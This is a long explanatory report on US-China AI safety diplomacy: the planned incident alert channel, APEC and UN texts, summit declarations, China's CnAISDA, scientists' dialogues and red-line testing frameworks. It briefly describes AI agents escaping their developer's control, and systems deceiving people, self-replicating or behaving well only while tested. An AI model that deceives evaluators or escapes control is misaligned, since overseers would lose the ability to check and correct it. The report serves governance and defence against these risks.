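If there were a working channel, the American developer would notice that its agents had escaped and tell its government. Officials in Washington would decide whether the case was serious enough to report. If so, they would send a message to a designated office in Beijing describing the model, what it had done and whether anyone had stopped it. The Chinese side could then protect other banks, ask questions and, most importantly, treat the break-in as an accident.

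Each of these steps needs a rule that both governments know in advance. The table compares what the channel needs with what officials had said in public by the end of November 2026.

| Element | Question to answer | Public position | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents must a government report? | "AI incidents"; Bessent speaks of "serious" ones | No |
| Sender | Who reports? | Either government, about its own country's models, according to Bessent | In outline, with no office named |
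| Recipient | Who receives the alert and is on duty at night? | Nothing | No |
| Deadline | How soon after discovery? | Bessent wants alerts to be prompt | No |
| Content | What must the alert include? | Nothing | No |
| Follow-up | What happens after an alert, or if a government fails to send one? | Nothing | No |

The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist, but on little else. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nothing had been set to trigger its use. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said who would staff the channel.

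Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, has published the fullest list of what the two countries still have to decide. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The article considers it realistic for the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government does not report, according to the article.

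These priorities are sensible, and at least some people around the Chinese delegation have evidently thought about how the channel would work. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that without reports there would be no record of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Reports would make the channel a source of evidence as well as an emergency line. The list is not an official Chinese position, though, and the account's demand for consequences would be hard to satisfy, because neither government is likely to accept a penalty imposed by the other.

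The reporting threshold is probably the hardest item to negotiate. If it is low, a government would have to report many minor failures and reveal much about its companies' models and their weaknesses. If it is high, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether it qualifies.

Open-weight models make it harder to determine which government should report an incident. Bessent's formula assumes that each incident involves a model belonging to one side. If criminals in a third country modify a Chinese open-weight model and use it against American hospitals, the Chinese developer may not know about the attack, in which case Beijing would have nothing to report.

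The channel also depends on companies, because developers are likely to find out first when one of their models misbehaves, and a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. In Lim and Kok's article, Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, called private-sector involvement a key missing element. China already has rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but neither text connects the channel to any domestic duty.

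A well-designed communication line is useless if nobody answers. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. "Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking", an article by Kelly and colleagues, proposes regular contact as the remedy. Talking regularly about small matters would at least show whether the right people answer.

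Sun is more hopeful about this than about most forms of cooperation. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries would only need to recognise that they share vulnerabilities for the mechanism to work, and would not have to trust each other first. He suggested named contact points, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents, which would fill several of the gaps in the table.

### Did the November exchange take place?

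Bessent said on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel.

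Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) also reported to Chinese readers that Bessent hoped to build the channel and discuss testing norms with China in Shenzhen. This agenda was more ambitious than that of the September texts, which do not mention testing.

The leaders discussed AI when they met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The article mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

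Public reports from the rest of November do not show that officials held the exchange. They may have met without announcing it, the leaders' conversation may have taken its place, or the meeting may have been postponed. If officials did meet, they announced no contact point, threshold or deadline for the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where both governments will have another chance to make an announcement.

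Describing his agreement with Xi, Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the phrase commits neither country to anything.

The next day, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

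If both governments stand by it, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covers only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because the leaders spoke of human control in 2024, and a person can arguably be "involved" just by approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. Nobody has defined a "major" action either.

The military agreement so far rests on the word of one American official, Bessent, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm it. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) observed a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

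### Chips, copying and the scope of the talks

The dialogue has not covered the main dispute over AI, which is about who may have the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He also described the American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks.

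On the same day, a journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The ministry replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups. China and the United States have not settled their dispute over distillation. George Chen of The Asia Group thought the two sides might discuss it at later meetings, once they had built some trust.

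China and the United States also disagree about what the talks are for. After the September summit, a foreign journalist told spokesperson Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism looked more like an American idea than a Chinese one. The journalist said China had wanted broad multilateral work that included ethical rules, while the United States had wanted something limited to safety and alerts between particular countries, and asked whether China had changed its position.

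Guo did not answer directly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. Wang Yi also called in October for globally applicable rules, but Trump rejected global regulation at the APEC meeting in November.

As written, the channel is close to what Bessent proposed on 20 September, and the Chinese text doesn't mention the UN or developing countries. China accepted a narrow mechanism without giving up its wider aims. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had argued that China would share information on incidents and testing methods on a reciprocal basis, but would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source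 models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

### Why both governments rejected a slowdown

The most demanding proposal for both countries came from a company, Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. He argued that regulation of this kind would need cooperation between the United States and China. According to Lim and Kok, he also wrote that China would gravely endanger other countries if it took the lead in AI, and he wanted the United States to actively prevent this.

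Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States win. Guo did not take up the idea of a slowdown when a journalist asked him about it in September.

China has serious reasons to distrust the proposal. Its best models are slightly behind the American ones, so if both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. The proposal came from a competitor of Chinese AI companies, in an essay that treated their success as a danger in itself. American chip controls, which apply only to China, already slow its developers down. Lim and Kok report that the Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would restrict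 its ability to catch up.

These objections concern the terms of a slowdown and the motives of its supporters. They do not show that frontier AI is safe enough to develop at full speed, and Chinese experts have not generally argued that it is. The think tank that cited Mythos in May used much the same language as Amodei's supporters to warn of loss of control.

Trump and China each object that a slowdown would put their own country behind the other, which cannot be true of both. Both fear that the other side would cheat or gain more. Equal limits that each country could verify would address much of that fear, but they would require far more access to the other country's AI companies than an incident channel does.

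## What has China proposed or signed at APEC, the UN and AI summits?

Besides WAICO and the talks with Washington, China has written or joined more than a dozen international texts on AI since 2023. None is a treaty, and governments mostly use them to encourage something, exchange views or schedule another meeting. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, one of the oldest, has the most on catastrophic risk. The newest texts, which APEC leaders adopted in Shenzhen in November 2026 with China as chair, hardly mention AI by name.

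### What APEC members promised

APEC works by consensus, so any member can block a sentence in a text, and each then decides how far to implement the text. APEC's leaders reaffirmed these "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" in the Shenzhen Outlook (APEC, 2026), the main text of the 2026 summit. The table compares the Outlook's passage on risk with those in two earlier texts, the AI Initiative that APEC (2025) adopted in Gyeongju and APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), from a forum in Chengdu, China.

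| Text | Operative words on safety | What each member decides for itself | Firmest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative (2026–2030) | "Continue efforts to enhance security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability"; "encourage voluntary" reviews of AI readiness and impact | Which efforts to make; whether to hold a review and what to examine | Progress reviews every year and a final one in 2030 |
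| Chengdu statement, 24 July 2026 | "Encourage AI development that prioritizes security"; "encourage member economies to consider policies that address risks" | Whether to have such policies, and for which risks | "Committed to organizing policy dialogues on AI" |
| Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November 2026 | "Encourage economies to address potential risks", such as data breaches, scams and malicious misuse of technology | Whether to act, and how | "Will support" responsible approaches to technology |

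South Korea proposed the APEC AI Initiative, according to MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025). Its security clause is tied to workforce, education and capacity-building policies and doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. The annual reviews give the Initiative more follow-up than the other two texts have, but officials will be reviewing a programme mostly about using AI, training people and building data centres.

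China's CAC hosted the Chengdu forum, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, opened it with a call for AI that is open, safe and people-centred. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was to turn AI into benefits for businesses and communities, rather than to develop more powerful models. The statement has the same emphasis, and its encouragement to "consider" a policy falls far short of a duty.

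One sentence in the statement does bear on frontier AI, saying that members should support open-source models "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". With open-weight models, any real assurance has to come before release. But the statement doesn't define "strong" and leaves each government to judge its own companies' models.

Ministers responsible for digital policy had agreed on the same sentence the day before, at a meeting in Chengdu chaired by China's industry minister, Li Lecheng. In their separate text, APEC (2026), the ministers acknowledged "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" as a risk. They used a slightly stronger verb, "call on", when asking members to promote innovation that addresses such risks. They reserved "deep concern" for online scams.

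### What China wanted in Shenzhen and what it got

China had planned a leaders' text called "Digital Economy & AI for Innovative Growth". In May it submitted an outline of the text to senior officials, APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Safety was a small part of the plan from the start. The last of the outline's six items, "Healthy Development and Risks Management", focused on the "secure and reliable development of AI", while the other five dealt with growth, connectivity, business, data and well-being.

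On 16 November, two days before the summit opened, APEC described a Chinese proposal that would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy and call for safe and trusted development, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) quotes him as listing "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" among the subjects discussed. He gave no details of the consensus, as Stan notes in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (2026).

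The leaders then adopted a statement on "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity" (APEC, 2026). It covers health care, education and energy, which suggests that it grew out of the Chinese proposal, but it leaves out the proposal's item on risk. The statement mentions AI only once, in the title of the 2025 Initiative, and the only kind of safety it mentions is occupational safety.

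The Outlook's wording also became less specific to AI. In July the ministers referred to the misuse of AI, but in November the leaders referred to the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". The leaders' paragraphs on innovation also mention AI only in the Initiative's title.

No official has explained the change. The title may have changed partly because the White House now calls AI "super intelligence" and China does not, and "digital and emerging technologies" avoids both terms. But the leaders could have kept the risk item in the same neutral words, so it is more likely that at least one member did not want it. The United States had the clearest motive, although nothing published shows that its negotiators removed it.

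At the leaders' meeting on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, EconoTimes reported. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks in a separate meeting with Trump the same day. In Xinhua's account, Xi addressed the call to the United States rather than to APEC as a whole.

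These approaches to governing AI conflict less than Euronews suggested, because a channel between two governments is not global regulation, and Trump had already agreed to one. The main disagreement is over China's larger aim of common rules for all countries. China had a year as APEC chair, two ministerial-level events and a summit at home to pursue that aim, but secured weaker language than it had proposed. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, saw "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the summit as a whole. That is a fair description of its results on AI safety, though China was not solely to blame.

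### The UN resolution and the Action Plan

At the United Nations, China has mainly worked on access to AI. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on capacity building, meaning training, computing resources and technical help for countries with little AI industry. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States supported the resolution, and China had co-sponsored a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that March.

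China's General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. It asks richer countries to help poorer ones but sets no amounts, and it leaves out military uses of AI. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which suits China's campaign against American export controls. China's outline for the APEC leaders' text in May 2026 contained almost the same phrase. The leaders instead adopted wording about a "market-oriented and innovation-driven" environment, so China again failed to get language that the whole General Assembly had accepted in 2024.

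China has followed up the resolution with workshops and, since December 2024, a Group of Friends at the UN that it leads with Zambia. These efforts are useful to other governments but do little to help control frontier models.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has more on safety than the resolution or any of the APEC texts. Its point on risk governance proposes timely risk assessments, oversight that varies with the level of risk, and a system for testing and evaluating AI. It also proposes that countries share information about threats and develop emergency responses. China therefore proposed a version of incident reporting more than a year before it agreed to set up a channel with Washington.

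The Plan is weak in form because China published it at its own conference, where other governments did not have to sign or reject it. It also sets no deadlines, assigns no tasks and includes no way to check whether China itself follows the recommendations. Foreign negotiators can still quote it to Chinese officials, for example when asking for test results on a Chinese model.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

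In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and neither covers military AI.

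According to AI Safety in China, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said in New York on 25 September 2025 that China supported both and that the proposed WAICO could complement them. The day before, he told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control at all times. He warned of lethal autonomous weapons and of terrorists misusing AI, and urged the major powers to prevent an arms race. At the same session, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI".

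The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Two of the 40 members are from China. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. They serve as individuals, so their work does not commit the Chinese government.

Supporting the panel requires little of China, because the panel's experts have no right to see a company's models or safety tests. But the panel could influence Chinese officials in a way that diplomatic texts do not. If experts from dozens of countries, including China, agree that a capability is dangerous, those officials will find it harder to treat the concern as an American attempt to hold China back.

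### Why China prefers the UN

China says AI rules should be made at the UN because every country belongs to it, which would give the rules a legitimacy that a smaller group's rules lack. This is a serious argument, because the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, have both adopted AI principles. China and most developing countries are not members and had no vote on those principles.

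The UN also suits China's interests. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority and often side with China. China has a veto in the Security Council. The UN Charter protects states from interference in their domestic affairs, which is useful to China because it doesn't want outside opinions on how it controls online content. UN decisions on AI are slow and usually need broad agreement, so they are unlikely to impose costs on Chinese companies soon.

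Both explanations can be true, but the second better predicts China's behaviour, because China does not insist on the UN when another forum suits it. It founded WAICO outside the UN system and accepted a two-country incident channel without asking for a UN role.

### Which summit declarations did China sign?

China's record at the AI summits is mixed. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks and build policies based on them, while recognising that national approaches could differ. The declaration is still the clearest statement on frontier AI that both China and the United States have signed.

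At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. The statement went further than the Bletchley declaration because the ministers intended to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. In February 2025 China signed the Paris summit's statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. It covers safety only briefly, after access, sustainability and jobs. In February 2026 China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which promotes secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary measures.

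China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is about the dangers that concern Western governments, so it does not sign only vague texts. But it has not since signed a summit text that adds to Bletchley on those dangers. It has also become more reluctant to endorse texts on military AI. At a separate series of summits on military AI, China endorsed the first call to action, in The Hague in February 2023, but neither of the next two texts, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text either.

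The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is the latest text that China has not signed. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either.

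Beijing does not appear to have given a reason for not joining the Call, and it is not clear whether France invited it. The content probably wasn't the obstacle, since China's own Action Plan proposes both testing and sharing information about threats. The format may have been, because the Call began with a few governments and several American companies, which is close to the kind of small group that China says should not set the rules.

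| Text | Date | China's role | Safety content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Catastrophic risks of frontier AI | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Thresholds for severe risks | None |
| UN capacity-building resolution | July 2024 | Proposed | Minor; mainly access | Recommendation |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Signed | Brief and general | None |
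| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Published | Testing, levels of risk, emergency response | None |
| UN resolution on the panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | Supported | Yearly assessment of evidence | Sets up two UN bodies, without regulatory powers |
| APEC AI Initiative | November 2025 | Joined | One clause on security and reliability | Voluntary, with yearly reviews |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary |
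| Chengdu forum statement | 24 July 2026 | Hosted | Security; safeguards for open-source models | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Did not sign | Outside testing, incident alerts | Voluntary |
| Shenzhen Outlook | 19 November 2026 | Chaired | Misuse of technology in general | Voluntary |
| Shenzhen statement on technology and jobs | November 2026 | Chaired | None on AI | Voluntary |

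## What do Chinese institutes and companies do with foreign partners on AI safety?

Chinese scientists were discussing catastrophic AI risks with foreign colleagues before their government signed the Bletchley Declaration. These contacts have since led to regular meetings, some joint research and a Chinese counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Researchers can meet without settling disputes over chips, so their work is easier to arrange than talks between governments. But researchers cannot commit a government to anything, and few of them decide what an AI company does.

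Much of the public evidence comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that describes itself as a social enterprise. It takes part in the work it reports on, for example by hosting forums and helping to write risk frameworks. Its figures are often the only ones available, but it has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is serious.

### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

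Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety at Bletchley in November 2023, and some Chinese experts soon wanted China to have one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the first open support for the idea to a conference in June 2024. Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

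None of them won outright. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, eight institutions jointly launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founders into three groups:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
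- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both under the industry ministry.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The best-known figures are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented the network to foreigners in Paris. The industry development centre is a less obvious member because it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to speak for development, or simply to provide administrative support.

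Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission became the first official to confirm this publicly. Despite this support, CnAISDA has no known power to demand a model from a company or to delay a release.

The British and American institutes are government bodies that test frontier models themselves, including for skills useful in cyberattacks. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers. CnAISDA is structured more like the Canadian and French institutes, which also bring together existing organisations.

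Its launch text nevertheless deals more directly with catastrophic risk than the French or Indian announcements of the previous month. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version only calls for early warnings about such systems, which is a weaker demand because it doesn't require anyone to define and measure a threshold.

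Both versions also say that countries should have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is in tension with China's open-weight releases, which Fu defended at the time of the launch. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find.

### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

CnAISDA has mostly organised meetings. In July 2025 it ran a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The session produced revised company safety commitments.

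At the next conference, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models and named loss of control over long tasks as one of three main risks. Participants discussed how countries could recognise each other's safety standards, but the organisers did not report an agreement or a joint test.

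Such a test would need a foreign partner. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the foreign safety institutes left China out when they formed their international network. A month after CnAISDA's launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which stops American organisations from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The listing makes technical exchanges legally uncertain, though it does not forbid conversation. Singapore has fewer such difficulties and has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

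Several CnAISDA members test models on their own. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a round of assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These assessments are closer to a safety institute's work than anything CnAISDA has done in its own name, but companies that expect bad results can decline to take part.

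### The scientists' dialogues

Western AI companies were holding private talks with Chinese experts before CnAISDA was founded. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI, which cited the Financial Times. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were reportedly absent, so the Chinese delegation consisted mainly of people who studied or advised on frontier models rather than people who built them.

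The most prominent series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also began in 2023. Its fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ended with a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. The signatories warned of growing evidence that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. They asked developers to provide assurance that their frontier systems are safe, and called for research into AI that is safe by design and for global commitments to "verifiable behavioral red lines".

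A behavioural red line is something an AI system must never do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Limits on a model's size or computing power, by contrast, would also restrict harmless models. A red line is "verifiable" if outsiders could check whether a system had crossed it. Checking this is difficult because a deceptive system might behave well during a test.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed the statement along with Yao, Xue, Fu and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia AI names only one signatory from a Chinese AI company, Stepfun co-founder Zhu Yibo. Not all Chinese institutions share the signatories' sense of urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely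 in the near term.

The dialogues also reach officials. During the same visit to China, Hinton met a vice-minister of science and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, a Politburo member. That July, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua also held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later, the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up their incident channel. No public evidence shows that the workshop led to the channel, but experts in both countries had begun to discuss the problem by then.

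In July 2026 Concordia AI hosted the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the Shanghai conference. Speakers included Bengio, Xue and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement among the main subjects. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which may then do the same, so progress could become too fast for humans to supervise.

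Three months later, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the trip, which also included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

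Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, recalled that the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia AI can report what Chinese experts think about this, but it cannot answer for the government. The visit's more modest value was that engineers at a leading American company heard about Chinese safety research from people who know it well and could ask how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

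Some of these contacts have led to joint publications. Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report, an evidence assessment led by Bengio, and Concordia AI worked with researchers at Oxford, MIT and Stanford on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Statements that Chinese bodies issue alone tend to be more general. In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific associations called for a "people-centered" approach and an open, fair global framework (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*).

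### How much safety research does China publish?

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten.

The count shows that more Chinese researchers are publishing on the subject, but little else. It compares two points in time, and the number of papers can jump before a conference deadline. Concordia AI also had to decide which papers were about frontier safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which reported the figures, does not explain how Concordia AI decided. A broad definition would include many papers on ordinary chatbot filters. Without a count of all Chinese AI papers, readers also cannot tell whether safety's share has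 grown.

Papers do not show what companies do with the results, or whether researchers can make a career of the work. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, said in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. If it works through a partner, project money has to pass through the partner's bank account. These rules favour large institutions like those in CnAISDA.

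### Testing models against red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the severe risks of general-purpose models. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. If the model crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

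The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that runs without human control. The two organisations tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against it and found that none had crossed a red line. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed tests in five of these areas, but not in biology or chemistry.

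The Shanghai researchers ran tests with Inspect, software from the British safety institute. AI Frontiers also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw their work converging with British and American evaluations in the risks they test and the methods they use. Shared software makes results easier to compare, and using it required no agreement between governments. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, wants to explore mutual recognition of test results between countries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

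Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers around the world. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the benchmarks, or standard tests, used for its ratings.

Some benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, for example through questions about cyberattacks or hacking exercises. Others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests about biology or resists 31 methods of jailbreaking (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The platform gives each model a capability score, a safety score, and a risk index that is highest for capable models with weak safeguards. Loss of control is hard to test directly, so the platform uses an honesty benchmark as one indirect measure.

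In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest recorded risk index had risen in a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Models that reason step by step were much more capable than others but no safer.

These results suggest that the safest models were American, but that a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its safety. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices in all four areas, and only they consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on resisting jailbreaks. Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba became riskier and then improved in the three areas of misuse. Risk rose most sharply in biology for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, and in loss of control for Grok, from the American company xAI.

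The 2026 updates are less reassuring. On 29 May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models would explain a large rise, but changes to the tests could explain part of it.

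The platform tests how models behave with their safeguards in place, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove those safeguards. A Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one with the same safety score can therefore present different risks.

### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to conduct red-teaming, fund safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. CAICT asked them to report by March 2025 on how they were doing this, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples to follow.

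The revised commitments that appeared at CnAISDA's session in July 2025 added a promise to take part in international dialogue and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots. They also called for companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk settings, but did not define either term. A website listed 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company.

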